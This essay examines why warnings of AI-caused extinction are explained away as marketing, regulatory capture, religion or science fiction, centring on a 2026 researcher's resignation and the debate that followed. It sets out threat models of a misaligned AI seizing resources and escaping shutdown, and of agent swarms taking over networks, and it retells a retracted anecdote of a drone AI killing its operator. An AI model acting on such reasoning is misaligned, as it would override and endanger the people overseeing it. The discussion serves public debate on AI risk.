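# Why warnings of AI catastrophe are explained away, and what research on risk communication shows

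## The warning, and what it means to explain it away

The extinction warning is the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans, or permanently take control from them. It reached a wide public in 2023, when executives and scientists, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked "the risk of extinction" from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as CGTN reported in *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023). People who support the warning want governments and companies to act on it. Critics reject it or think other problems come first, and some of them explain why people make the claim instead of discussing the claim itself.

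The warning rests on roughly the following argument. Engineers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and a system that scores well may have learned to pursue something its makers never intended. They can fix this in a weak system, but it may be impossible to fix in one that outdoes people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. The makers would permanently lose control, and people would die because they were in the way or because the system had a use for the resources they need to live. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) traces the two main premises to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, though Goertzel has little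 sympathy for the movement that took them up. The first premise is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system might want anything. The second is that an agent pursuing any goal hard enough will seize resources and destroy whatever stands in its way.

Many advocates also argue that AI that helps to design better AI could improve so fast that it becomes unmanageable before anyone has worked out how to check it. So the warning is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, and advocates can think today's chatbots are fairly safe without contradicting themselves.

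### Two kinds of killer robot

The phrase "killer robots" has two meanings, which is a problem for anyone who dismisses the warning by saying that killer robots are not real. Autonomous weapons, which pick out and attack targets without a further human decision, are real. Armies have had the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on any radar that starts transmitting, since the 1990s. Such weapons carry out a mission that a commander gave them. The second meaning is the machine in films that turns on humanity. C4ISRNET's *How the myth of 'killer robots' challenges AI integration* uses the phrase in this second sense. In it, an expert complains that the Hollywood notion of military AI rising up makes people reluctant to adopt the actual technology.

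The extinction warning fits neither meaning well. The scenario it describes requires only software that can act through networks, bank accounts and people, not a robot or a weapon. It does end the way the films do, and advocates sometimes make the comparison themselves. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation takes up most of what follows, said in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator.'" It is true that no Terminator exists, but that doesn't address the claim about what companies may build in the next few years.

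### Truth, sincerity and origin

People discussing the warning tend to confuse three questions: whether the danger is real (truth), whether those who warn of it believe what they say (sincerity), and what caused them to believe it (origin). A landlord who wants his tenants out may tell them that the building is unsafe. He may be lying, or he may have convinced himself that it is true, but the building may be unsafe in either case.

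Whether a warning is true, whether the speaker is sincere and where the belief came from are separate questions that need different evidence. Mechanisms, experiments, trends and the arguments connecting them to the predicted outcome bear on whether the warning is true. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, asks whether an insider is reporting an experiment, extrapolating a trend or giving a personal judgement of probability, which is useful because speakers often use the same tone for all three. Evidence of sincerity includes what people say in private, what they give up and whether their conduct fits their words. Evidence of a belief's origin is biographical, such as the speaker's teachers, friends, employers and salary, and the films they have seen. An answer to one question can be evidence about another without settling it. For example,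 an expert's sincere belief is some evidence that the belief is true.

### Substituted explanations

A substituted explanation is an account of why people give a warning, offered in place of an answer to whether the warning is true. Consider a listener who takes it as given that "killer robots are not real" and then hears a person who builds AI systems announce that they may kill everyone. If the danger existed, it would be the obvious reason for the builder's alarm, since he has looked closely at the systems and they frightened him. The listener's premise rules that out, so the alarm needs another explanation. The listener may suppose that the builder profits by it, belongs to a movement, has seen too many films, or is unwell.

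Each of these guesses is reasonable, because each is true of somebody, and looking for the right one can turn up real facts about shareholdings and donors. But the search assumes from the start that the warning is false, and nothing it turns up tests that assumption, even though it can feel like an investigation of the warning. Hearing the same warning from more experts doesn't lead to a test either. If ten experts share the alarm, the explanation expands from one man's motive to a company's campaign, and then to the mentality of a whole industry.

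There is nothing wrong with explaining why people hold a belief after showing that it is false. Historians of medicine ask why doctors went on bleeding patients, and nobody accuses them of dodging the question of whether bleeding worked. Whether an explanation substitutes for a refutation depends on its place in the argument. The same sentence about investors or science fiction can supplement a refutation in one essay and replace the refutation in another.

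### The Coxon resignation

Coxon, then 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for about three years, mainly at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He resigned on 8 September 2026. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) describes a thread of seven posts in which he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He also said that executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private.

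The thread passed 100 million views within days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares that with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, and with roughly a million in the first two days for Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026.

Coxon denied the marketing explanation before anyone had applied it to him, which suggests it was already familiar. His most quoted sentence is about what the builders sincerely believe. A few days later he made a claim about the danger itself, telling the BBC there was "a strong chance" that humanity would end in the near term if development does not slow soon, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). Much of the argument that followed went wrong because people answered one of these claims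 as though it were the other.

His former colleagues mainly addressed the question of sincerity. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Less than an hour and a half after Coxon's post, he replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects this and similar posts. Hubinger is an excellent witness to what people at Anthropic believe. His estimate concerns whether the warning is true, and he presented it as his own judgement, though it is an informed one. In a follow-up he called the risk from present models low and said that his worry was superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Newspapers put the number in their headlines, where readers can't easily distinguish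 his personal estimate from his report of what people at Anthropic believe.

Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival and that the fear was "not galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's writers reasonably asked whether he would still say so once the company's planned stock market listing had made him rich. Coxon had a better answer to such doubts. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing more to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI. The forgone money is decent evidence that he means what he says, but not evidence of what AI will do.

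In 2023, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus questioned the insiders' sincerity, asking the signatories of the one-line statement why they were working on AI at all if they believed it. During the Coxon week, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, blamed commercial incentives and developers' belief that they are racing others who would build the technology less safely. He also wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. Even if the developers' reasoning is poor, it explains how they could believe the warning and still work on AI.

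The charge of publicity-seeking denies that a warning is sincere, or at least makes its sincerity irrelevant. A commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, makes the charge in full and adds one of party politics. The commentator calls the resignation "an op". He argues that Anthropic was slipping behind OpenAI, and that a public panic would make its product look powerful while bringing in regulation that could finish off its competitors. He points out that officers of three AI policy groups reposted Coxon within fifteen minutes, and that all three groups, or their affiliates, had received money from a fund advising Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. He also notes that nearly all the governors and members of Congress who took up the thread were Democrats, and calls Coxon a political operative. Most reporters treated the Anthropic staff who had vouched for Coxon as corroboration,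 but he suggests that they make the regulatory scheme more plausible, since they too would gain from a panic. His explanation has expanded to include the new witnesses, as one would expect from the logic above.

But the same commentary also addresses whether the warning is true. Its author says more than once that the concerns deserve to be taken seriously, whatever the motives behind them. He argues that most critical infrastructure has no connection to the internet, and that Coxon never explains how AI gets from hacking a website to destroying humanity. The strength of these arguments doesn't depend on whether Coxon has friends in politics.

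People on the left were suspicious too. On the same day that some on the right saw the thread as an operation on behalf of the Democrats, critics on the left saw the oligarchs at work. In Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Josh Marshall observed that mostly left-leaning critics of AI were "reflexively" answering that the companies were just trying to scare people. He thought this response was too easy and fit a little too well with what his side already assumed.

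Goertzel is more careful, and his essay is the clearest example of a reply that addresses only where a belief came from. He grants that Coxon's belief "seems heartfelt" but disputes the story that Coxon was a programmer frightened by his own work. Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", and is said to have received a scholarship in 2022 from a foundation close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. (Goertzel calls the exact sum online gossip.) On this account, Coxon was already worried when he joined the laboratories. If that is right, his case should count for less as an example of someone persuaded by the evidence, but his background doesn't change how much weight Hubinger and Marks deserve or how great the danger is.

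On 24 September the outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, claimed that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim on a web forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If the claim is true, it would count against his candour about the publicity campaign. Judging what he believes about AI would take further evidence, and judging whether he is right would take much more.

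"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions that some people develop in long conversations with chatbots. In September, it was also used to explain AI researchers' warnings. *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) calls the extinction claim preposterous and says Coxon is "huffing the fumes". Hamiel argues that the scenario relies on superintelligence, which does not exist, and on rapid self-improvement, for which he sees no evidence. Hubinger had written that same week that, by Anthropic's account, self-improvement was coming faster than the company had expected, so evidence could settle that part of the dispute. Most of Hamiel's explanation, however, is about where the belief comes from. He cites dystopian films, closed social circles, the rewards of an audience and laboratories that enjoy the attention. He finds it telling that the companies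 did not push back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had in fact said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", which is consistent with both marketing and sincere agreement.

Six weeks later, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson took up the label in *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem* (2026). She applies it to a different belief, that Anthropic's models may deserve moral consideration, and hedges on sincerity by writing that the company's people believe this "or say they believe" it. Unlike a marketing stunt, psychosis requires sincere belief, so a critic who accuses the same person of both has to choose. The critic could instead say that the staff are frightened and the executives are calculating. This is coherent, but it fits poorly with Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority.

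Many reactions addressed none of the three questions. Interconnects, the newsletter of the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, explained why the thread had spread ("fear sells"). So did Lichtenberg, who pointed to a public already angry about data centres and to what economists call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. He adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as readily as a false one. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon had not told anyone what to do. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop". That is a remark about origin, though he also said that markets and cooperation with government could mitigate the harms. Whatever his reasons, David Sacks, an adviser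 to President Trump, was demanding an answer on truth when he wanted Anthropic's share offering paused until someone had investigated the claims.

Marcus's reply of 10 September, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (Marcus, 2026), kept the questions furthest apart. It begins by defending Coxon. Marcus objects to lies about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, to a thread that cast him "without real evidence" as a Democratic operative, and to the description of him as entry-level. He also sides with the insiders on sincerity. He writes that there is good reason to think at least some of these companies believe what they say, and he finds it terrifying that they carry on regardless. He then disputes the claim itself, arguing that machines are not trying to take over and are not yet superintelligent. Advocates can answer him because he identifies what is missing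 from their case. Even if machines had both the motive and the intelligence, he argues, someone would still have to show how the two together lead to the death of every last human, and he has never seen an advocate do that with any sophistication.

Marcus also writes that every time the doomers scream, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", and he thinks a decade of such talk has, on balance, made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful. This claim is about consequences, so it can be true even if every speaker is sincere. It is close to what the historian Lee Vinsel calls criti-hype, criticism that repeats a technology's own sales pitch.

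## The view that the warnings serve the companies that give them

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021. Richard Seymour quotes his definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). The standard example is Facebook. The writer Cory Doctorow recounts in his 2023 Pluralistic post *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* that critics accused the company for years of hacking people's dopamine loops to control their behaviour. An advertiser deciding whether to pay 40 percent extra for Facebook's ads could take that accusation as a recommendation. Doctorow thinks the mind control was largely a boast. He argues that the critics, by repeating it, drew attention away from duller sources of Facebook's power, such as buying up competitors and lobbying against privacy law.

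In the Facebook case, outsiders advertised the company by mistake. The AI case is stranger because many of the people who say the product could kill everyone also make it. Vinsel himself discussed AI doom as criti-hype in an interview for Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, and several critics adopted the term after Coxon's resignation.

### Why danger would sell

Doctorow's best example is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, told at a conference in 2023. Hamilton said that in a simulation, an AI drone had killed its human operator because the operator kept calling off its attacks. No such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton later said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment. Doctorow asks why an officer would make up a story that seems like a reason to close his own department. He answers that a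 drone able to work out which human is in its way, and where he sits, is very clever, and any air force would want it once engineers had fixed its flaws.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, applies the same reasoning to office software. An AI that can wipe out civilization "can surely handle some work emails", he writes in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is speculative, the companies need investors to expect something far bigger than present sales, and that a technology that could end the species sounds bigger than anything else. Doctorow made a harsher version of this argument in 2023. He thought AI was unfit for every high-stakes use, and that without those uses the companies would have little to sell except filler for web pages.

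That description of the products is out of date. Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that by June 2026 AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. But even with better products, the companies still need large expectations. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that before its share offering Anthropic was boasting of a market worth $30 trillion.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer Cal Newport imagines Ford publishing a glossy report to say that its F-150 pickups might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport's point is that this would be absurd. His comparison also exposes a gap in the marketing explanation, since Ford would never publish such a report because people would stop buying the trucks. The best answer is that AI companies sell intelligence, so a warning about how intelligent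 their products could become may also advertise them. But the extinction warning also says that the makers may be unable to control the AI, and it is hard to see who would pay more for that. Doctorow replies that buyers will treat the faults of a powerful AI as early problems that will be fixed. That may be true of some buyers, but he offers no evidence of it.

Critics also object to the forecasts themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) writes that insiders give round numbers, such as 10, 20 or 30 percent, and journalists print them without asking how people would die. He adds that these insiders have been raising alarms for years and that none of their warnings has come true. Serazio makes the same point in an essay that opens with a frontier model behaving deviously, alarmed researchers and a call for an immediate moratorium.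 He then reveals that he is describing March 2023, when Elon Musk and others signed an open letter asking for a pause. The alarm has returned after hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

The two halves of this complaint don't fit together well, because a forecast too vague to check can't have failed. The 2023 letter was about AI systems more powerful than those of its day, so three years without a catastrophe are weak evidence against it. Jones's list also includes broken promises, such as Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. These promises show that technology executives are poor forecasters, but they were not warnings. A better complaint is that someone who never gives a date can repeat a warning forever without damaging his reputation.

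Amodei has at least given a warning with a time frame. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction. He said only that this could become possible, so a year without such an attack wouldn't strictly disprove the warning, but by September 2027 readers will have a fair idea of whether it was reasonable.

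### Three accusations

"It's marketing" can mean that the companies are lying, that they believe their warnings and happen to profit from them, or that they want the government to pass rules their rivals can't meet.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt comes close to calling the warnings lies. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, from 2023, she collects Sam Altman's many public remarks about being scared of AI and concludes, "The paranoia is the marketing." Doctorow writes of pitchmen who aim to "convince suckers". The headline of Marx (2026), *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, says the companies promote this belief to fill their pockets, but in the opening paragraphs Paris Marx urges only caution, because the industry may not be the most trustworthy source on its own future.

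Other critics don't question the speakers' honesty. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe everything they say. Serazio thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and points out that a risk can be real and also good for a share offering. The law professor Ryan Calo had already taken this position in 2023, in an Undark article about the one-sentence statement on extinction. He wrote that "doomsaying is great marketing", though he knew many of the signatories, counted some as friends and thought most of them were genuinely concerned.

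Seymour explains how a sincere fear of AI can become a reason to raise money. If AI is extremely dangerous, it matters a great deal who builds it, and conscientious developers need to build it before reckless ones do. A founder who believes this can also use it to persuade investors, since the case for funding a company that worries about the danger grows stronger as the technology seems more dangerous. Seymour traces this reasoning to the founding of OpenAI in 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for competing with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought.

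The accusation about rules is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Doctorow predicted in 2023 that AI companies would ask for licences that outlaw open-source competitors, or for rules that let lagging companies catch up. People on both the left and the right share this suspicion. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, objects to an approval regime altogether.

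These accusations imply different behavior. A liar should stop giving the warnings once they do him more harm than good, while someone who believes them should continue even at some personal sacrifice. A firm that wants to shut out rivals should support rules that hurt those rivals more than itself, and oppose the rest.

### What the companies and their staff have done

The timing looks bad for the companies, because Coxon's thread and Amodei's call for a slowdown both appeared while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf points out that Anthropic was also winning the AI race and had made a profit two quarters in a row. On 19 November it sold about $81 billion of stock, the largest such offering on record according to the Associated Press, so two months of talk about extinction evidently hadn't scared investors away.

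But AI companies are nearly always raising money, so almost any warning would coincide with some fundraising. The September warnings also put the offering at risk, since Sacks wanted it paused until someone had investigated them. And Amodei has not always emphasized danger when he needed money. In October 2024, while Anthropic was seeking investment, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a very long essay about how good life with AI could be. He still tends to begin with the benefits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the extinction warning seriously, calls this the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays.

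Serazio's own research is some evidence against the idea that companies frighten people on purpose. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. The advertisers suggest using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. Companies pay for these commercials and control every word, and they apparently don't use them to talk about extinction.

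Their lobbying is harder to defend. Altman signed the statement on extinction in 2023 and, as Calo noted, also warned that OpenAI would pull out of Europe if regulation there became too burdensome. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave the bill lukewarm support. A person can believe in a danger and still think a particular law is bad, but some companies do seem to have been willing to warn of the danger and unwilling to accept regulation to address it.

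The same record counts against the regulatory capture explanation, because these firms were fighting regulation. If critics treat opposition to a law as proof that the warnings are insincere, and support for a law as proof of capture, no lobbying could contradict their explanation. They need to examine what the particular rules would do.

The marketing explanation also fits poorly with the history. The subtitle of Ball (2026), *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction scenario as a story imposed by the AI industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute concerned with superintelligent AI in 2000, before that industry existed. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in early 2015, before he had an AI company to promote. Amodei was working on AI risk by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed.

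Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known people giving the warning, suspect that around 2015 a talented executive could get attention and a few tens of millions of dollars by telling worried funders that AI might end the world. They concede this in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). So the early dates show that AI companies didn't invent the warning to sell their products, but some people may still have gained from it.

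Most of the AI industry does not act as if fear sells its products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the whole industry buys, says he has never once worried about the technology. Critics can reply that a frightening reputation suits a specialist AI laboratory better than a company with many other businesses. This is fair, but the claim then applies only to a handful of firms, not to the industry.

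Altman is the best candidate for someone who warned of AI catastrophe while doing so was financially useful. He talked openly about extinction when OpenAI was a young non-profit looking for donors, but in 2024 he wrote an essay on the coming age of AI that did not mention it. Either a change in his views or a change in his audience could explain the difference.

Some people have given the warning against their own financial interest. Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and was ready to lose millions of dollars in equity rather than promise not to criticise the company. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, had stayed in academia. Weiss-Blatt argues that people outside the companies have their own incentive, because panic is what some of them sell. She notes that Musk's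 foundation gave 3.5 million of the 4 million euros in the 2021 budget of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Donations explain how an advocacy group pays its staff, but not why an engineer would give up a fortune or why scientists as eminent as Hinton and Bengio would need the attention.

The largest body of evidence on insiders is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter by employees of AI companies. The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the letter on 28 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171.

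A sceptic could point out that signing this letter alongside one's boss carries little risk, and that the signatories ask only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown itself. They also announce that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which is good advertising. But a lie would need the cooperation of more than a thousand people at firms that compete fiercely for staff and customers. The signatories' personal comments don't read like a campaign for protection from rivals either. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wants the laboratories to begin designing ways to slow down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

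Yudkowsky and Soares think people who believe the warning keep building AI partly because belief comes in degrees. Amodei once put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, then pointed out that this left a 75 to 90 percent chance of everything going fine. Bridge engineers, by comparison, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many executives accept the arguments in the abstract without picturing their own friends dead. They quote Altman's remark that AI would most likely end the world, "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". They don't think someone who really took in what he was saying could have believed it.

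They acknowledge that their explanation is a guess about what other people think. It is still more plausible than a conspiracy to lie or a company full of employees who expect to die but keep working there.

### The rules Amodei asked for

At the end of November, after the share sale, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He outlined a law for frontier AI companies with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way of pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

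Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He stated his own position in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and to stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He would rather discipline the companies through product liability, which makes them pay for the harm they cause, than through official approval. He also said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fear was "becoming a panic".

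Sacks's demand is a good test of sincerity, because a company that fears its own product doesn't need a law to slow down. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees answer that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That answer is convenient, but an honest person under that pressure would give it too. Anthropic has gone some way towards meeting the test. Amodei disclosed a delay to its training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and the company has begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but outsiders can't easily check how much.

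Parts of Amodei's plan would suit Anthropic well. If everyone slows down together, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei came close to saying so in a September essay, where he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the same essay he said that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. His stated reason is that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. In most industries, competitors who agreed on how fast to improve their products would be running a cartel, and he concedes that some of the coordination is "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. He also wants to keep export controls, which hold back Chinese competitors by denying them advanced chips.

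Other parts would be a strange way to keep out rivals. A government veto over risky training would first restrict whichever company trains the most powerful models, which by Karpf's account was Anthropic. Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, both responded favourably to the September plan, which would be odd if its main effect were to keep them behind. This is consistent with Doctorow's theory, because he expected companies in second place to want regulation too. But if leaders and laggards would both ask for rules out of self-interest, we can learn very little about a company's motives from its asking for them.

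However, regulatory capture can happen without anyone planning it. Officials who have to judge whether a training run is safe will depend on people who understand training runs, and most of those people work for the companies or used to. Even a law that Amodei drafted in good faith could end up protecting Anthropic. Karpf asks who should set the pace even if Amodei's concern is genuine, and that seems the right way to frame the question. He objects to leaving the industry to police itself, and he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse.

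### Profit without a plan

Deliberate deceit may explain why some individuals warn of AI catastrophe, but it doesn't explain the warnings in general. Regulatory capture is a reasonable prediction about how AI law could turn out, but it doesn't explain well why people give the warnings. More plausibly, most of them believe what they say, with varying conviction, and saying it has helped some of their companies.

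Some of the best evidence for this view comes from Amodei. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of one of these practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in adopting it. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei considers this a virtue of the strategy, and perhaps it is, but by his account Anthropic gains from being known for its concern about AI's risks.

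The warnings can serve the companies without anyone planning it. In 2015 some people worried that aligning a superintelligence might be as hard as launching a rocket, and Yudkowsky and Soares write, "None of them founded OpenAI." The people who did start laboratories had mostly heard the arguments and convinced themselves that building the technology would be all right. That left the industry run by people who worried enough to talk about extinction but still had enough hope to raise money, and all of them could have been sincere.

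It is much harder to establish how much money the warnings bring in today. Serazio points out that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the alarm of 2023. But the products also improved enormously over the same years, and companies whose leaders dismiss the danger grew rich too. In 2015, a few tens of millions of dollars from frightened donors could establish a laboratory. A company that can raise $81 billion in a single offering has less use for frightening warnings, and more to lose if a government acts on them.

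## The view that the fear comes from religion, ideology or science fiction

Many critics think that people who warn of extinction from AI are usually sincere and make no money from the warning, but believe it for bad reasons. These critics trace the fear to an apocalyptic religious tradition, an ideology descended from eugenics, old stories about creations that turn on their makers, or the habits of the technology business.

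James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is unusually frank about setting aside whether warnings of AI catastrophe are true. In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, he writes that the question is "not whether they are right, since they are not", but why anyone makes them. His main evidence that they are wrong is a list of earlier panics that proved unfounded.

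An explanation of this kind can still count against the warning, if it shows that people would believe the warning even if it were false. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It goes as follows:

1. People believe the extinction warning because of some cause, C.
2. C would have led them to believe it whether or not it was true.
3. So their belief is unjustified.

If a boy's older brother tells him every night that there is a burglar downstairs, the boy has no good reason to believe him, because the brother would say so on any night. There may still be a burglar, since an unjustified belief can be true. If the boy also hears breaking glass, his brother's habits matter little. A critic who wants to debunk the warning therefore has to show that the cause he proposes would have produced the belief without the evidence, not just that the cause is plausible.

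### An apocalypse without God

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave the religious explanation its usual name in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies fit to live in it. He found the same elements in popular science books by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. These writers complain that human bodies learn slowly and die, expect machine intelligence to overtake ours suddenly, and promise that people will live forever by copying their minds into computers. Moravec also expects to bring back the dead by simulating them.

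The beliefs Geraci describes in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) are hopes rather than fears. He quotes Moravec's prediction that "antisocial software would sell poorly", so that manufacturers would soon stop making it. Geraci doesn't try to debunk these hopes. He thinks they deserve attention because they influence funding and policy, "whether or not they are plausible".

In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Ruby Thelot compares warnings of AI catastrophe to religious stories of the end of the world. Thelot divides these stories into six stages: a soiled world, a prophecy, a time of tribulation, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue by a higher power, and a utopia. In the AI version, superintelligence is the Antichrist and the researcher who works out how to align it is the saviour. Thelot concludes from these similarities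 that the warnings matter less for policy and are more interesting "as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

The match between AI warnings and religious prophecy combines the beliefs of people who disagree. The utopia comes mostly from AI's optimists, and the destruction from people who think those optimists are about to get everyone killed. Thelot writes of a cataclysm that has to happen before paradise can arrive, but people who warn of AI catastrophe don't think everyone's death would lead to paradise. Even a perfect match would prove little about whether the danger is real. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. Asteroids do hit planets, and an astronomer who found one heading for Earth would also sound like a prophet.

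A religious inheritance doesn't seem to be enough to make people expect AI to kill them, whatever the evidence. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist and a severe critic of the AI safety movement, recalls in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that many people in the field used to laugh when Elon Musk talked about AI as the devil. Far fewer laugh now, though Western culture hasn't become more Christian since. The roboticist Hans Moravec had the same inheritance and wasn't frightened of AI.

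Geraci suggests looking at Japan as a better test of the idea. Shinto and Buddhism allow manufactured objects to be sacred, and Shinto priests often performed a ceremony when Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots. If Christianity explains the fear of AI, the fear should be rarer in Japan than among people in Christian countries who know as much about the technology. But Geraci's evidence concerns how warmly the Japanese welcome robots, not whether they expect robots to kill them, and he says the subject needs considerably more data.

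Thelot raises a more serious objection by citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, all of them wrong so far. It is reasonable to doubt new ones. However, nobody would be left to add a correct prediction to the list, and most of the people on it based their predictions on a religious tradition rather than on experiments. The list is a good reason to demand strong evidence from AI researchers, but it doesn't show whether they have any.

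Sigal Samuel, a Vox journalist trained in philosophy, makes a more careful version of the comparison. Her essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book is headlined *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, although she writes that many of their arguments are "alarmingly compelling". Reading them and then their critics, who regard AI as a normal technology, felt to her like looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. She concludes that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence, methods of prediction and values fit together so tightly that a faulty part is hard to see. She recommends taking both worldviews apart and inspecting the pieces, which sends the reader back to the evidence, so hers is not a debunking argument.

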